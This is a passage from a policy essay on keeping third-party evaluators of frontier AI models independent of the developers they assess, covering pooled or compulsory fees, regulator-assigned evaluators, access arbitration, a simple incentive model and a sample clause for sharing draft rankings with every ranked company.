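A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start, so no single developer could withhold an evaluator's fee. But the Forum consists of developers, and a voluntary fund lasts only as long as its members keep paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, similarly relies on Meta to top up its trust, even though Meta can't take back the $130 million it has already put in. Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory and have a separate administrator pay evaluators as they complete agreed stages of the work.

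In the earlier model of METR's incentives, an evaluator publishes an unflattering claim only if its value exceeds *d* × (*A* + *F*), where *d* is the added risk of losing the developer, *A* the value of access and *F* the fee. If *d* is 10%, *A* is 80 and *F* is 20, the threshold is 10. Removing the fee lowers it only to 8, so an evaluator that values access highly will behave almost as before.

A rule could stop AI developers from choosing their evaluators but still require them to pay for the evaluation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and charge the firm for it. Under the scheme proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, an AI developer could object to its assigned evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. The evaluator could then be harsh without losing its next assignment,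 so *d* should fall.

The developer's influence won't fall much if it can still give an unwelcome evaluator a weak version of the model and slow answers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore add an arbitration authority that could order a developer to provide access. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding information wouldn't get the developer a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from unjustified refusals.

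This is the remedy that addresses evaluators' dependence on developers for access, provided that someone other than the developer can enforce it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers some support. In twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, groups that controlled the design of a test but not the models, computing and funding behind it never achieved more than partial independence. That result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to criticise a provider without risking access, but it still shows what has to change.

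The drawbacks are that enforcement probably needs a law, and that whoever assigns evaluators and orders access becomes powerful too. A government could use that power against a company it disliked.

*Keeping both and equalising the channel.* Evaluators can do this now, without new laws or money from anyone else. In the earlier example, an evaluator that fixed 80% of the errors hurting a developer and 10% of those helping it left a bias of 1.75 points. If rivals and critics reported enough errors to raise the second figure to 60%, the bias would fall to

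5 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.5 points.

If most of the evidence were private and the figure reached only 30%, the bias would still be 1.25 points. Equal correction should therefore work best for rankings of public models and worst for investigations inside a company. It also does nothing about access dependence, because nobody can ask to correct a criticism that the evaluator left out of its first draft.

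### A model clause

An evaluator could use the following wording for any ranking, no matter who pays for it. A company that buys an evaluation would accept the clause as part of its contract.

> We will send our draft on the same day to every company we rank, whether or not it has paid us or cooperated with us. Each company will see its own results in full and every other company's scores and test settings. We will send any other organisation we discuss the passages about it. Recipients will have ten working days to respond, and may report factual errors in anything we send them, including errors that make a score too high. We will not extend the deadline for one company alone. We will not change our tone, emphasis or conclusions on request, but we will publish a short reply from any recipient that wants one. If a correction changes how we test one model, we will make the equivalent change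 for all of them. We make the final decision, and we will mark any finding still in dispute when we publish. We will keep a public log of every request, the organisation that made it, our decision, our reasons and any change in score, with confidential details described in general terms. The log will also list any company that withdrew, and when. After publication, anyone may report a factual error. We will answer within ten working days and record the request and its outcome in the same log, without naming individuals who ask us not to.
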